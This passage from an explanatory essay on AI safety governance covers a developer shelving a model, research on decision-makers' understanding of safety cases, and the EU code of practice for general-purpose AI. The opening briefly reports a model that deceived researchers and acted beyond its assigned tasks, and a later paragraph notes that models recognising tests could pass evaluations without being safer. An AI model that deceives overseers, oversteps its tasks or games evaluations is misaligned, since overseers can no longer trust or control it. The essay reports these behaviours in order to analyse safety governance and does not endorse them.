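A developer can apply its own safety standard even when that means giving up a valuable product. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was valuable because it was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

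The decision is good evidence that the bar was real. To judge whether it was high enough, outsiders would need to know what the bar was, whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results, and how far short the model fell. They would also need to know how OpenAI treats models that pass, since a model that recognises its tests could meet the same bar without being any safer.

The people who make these decisions also need to understand the safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a coherent case that nobody at the company understands. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and do not understand, and show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument. The researchers have devised tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone. Such tests could identify an executive who signed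 the case without understanding it, but an executive who passed them all could still accept too much risk.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society on a large scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

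The code's chapter on safety and security leaves developers to define acceptable risk, but each signatory must describe and justify how it will decide whether its model's risks are acceptable. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

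This is stricter than a purely voluntary framework, because a developer must write down its criteria and defend them to the Commission's AI Office. The required safety margin should also allow for weak tests. If a model recognises most of its evaluations as tests, the developer should leave a wider gap between the measured result and the limit, or explain why it has not.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge a developer whose criteria are vague or whose evidence is poor. But the code sets no common limit on risk, so two developers could justify different tiers for the same danger, and the Commission would have to decide case by case whether each was strict enough.
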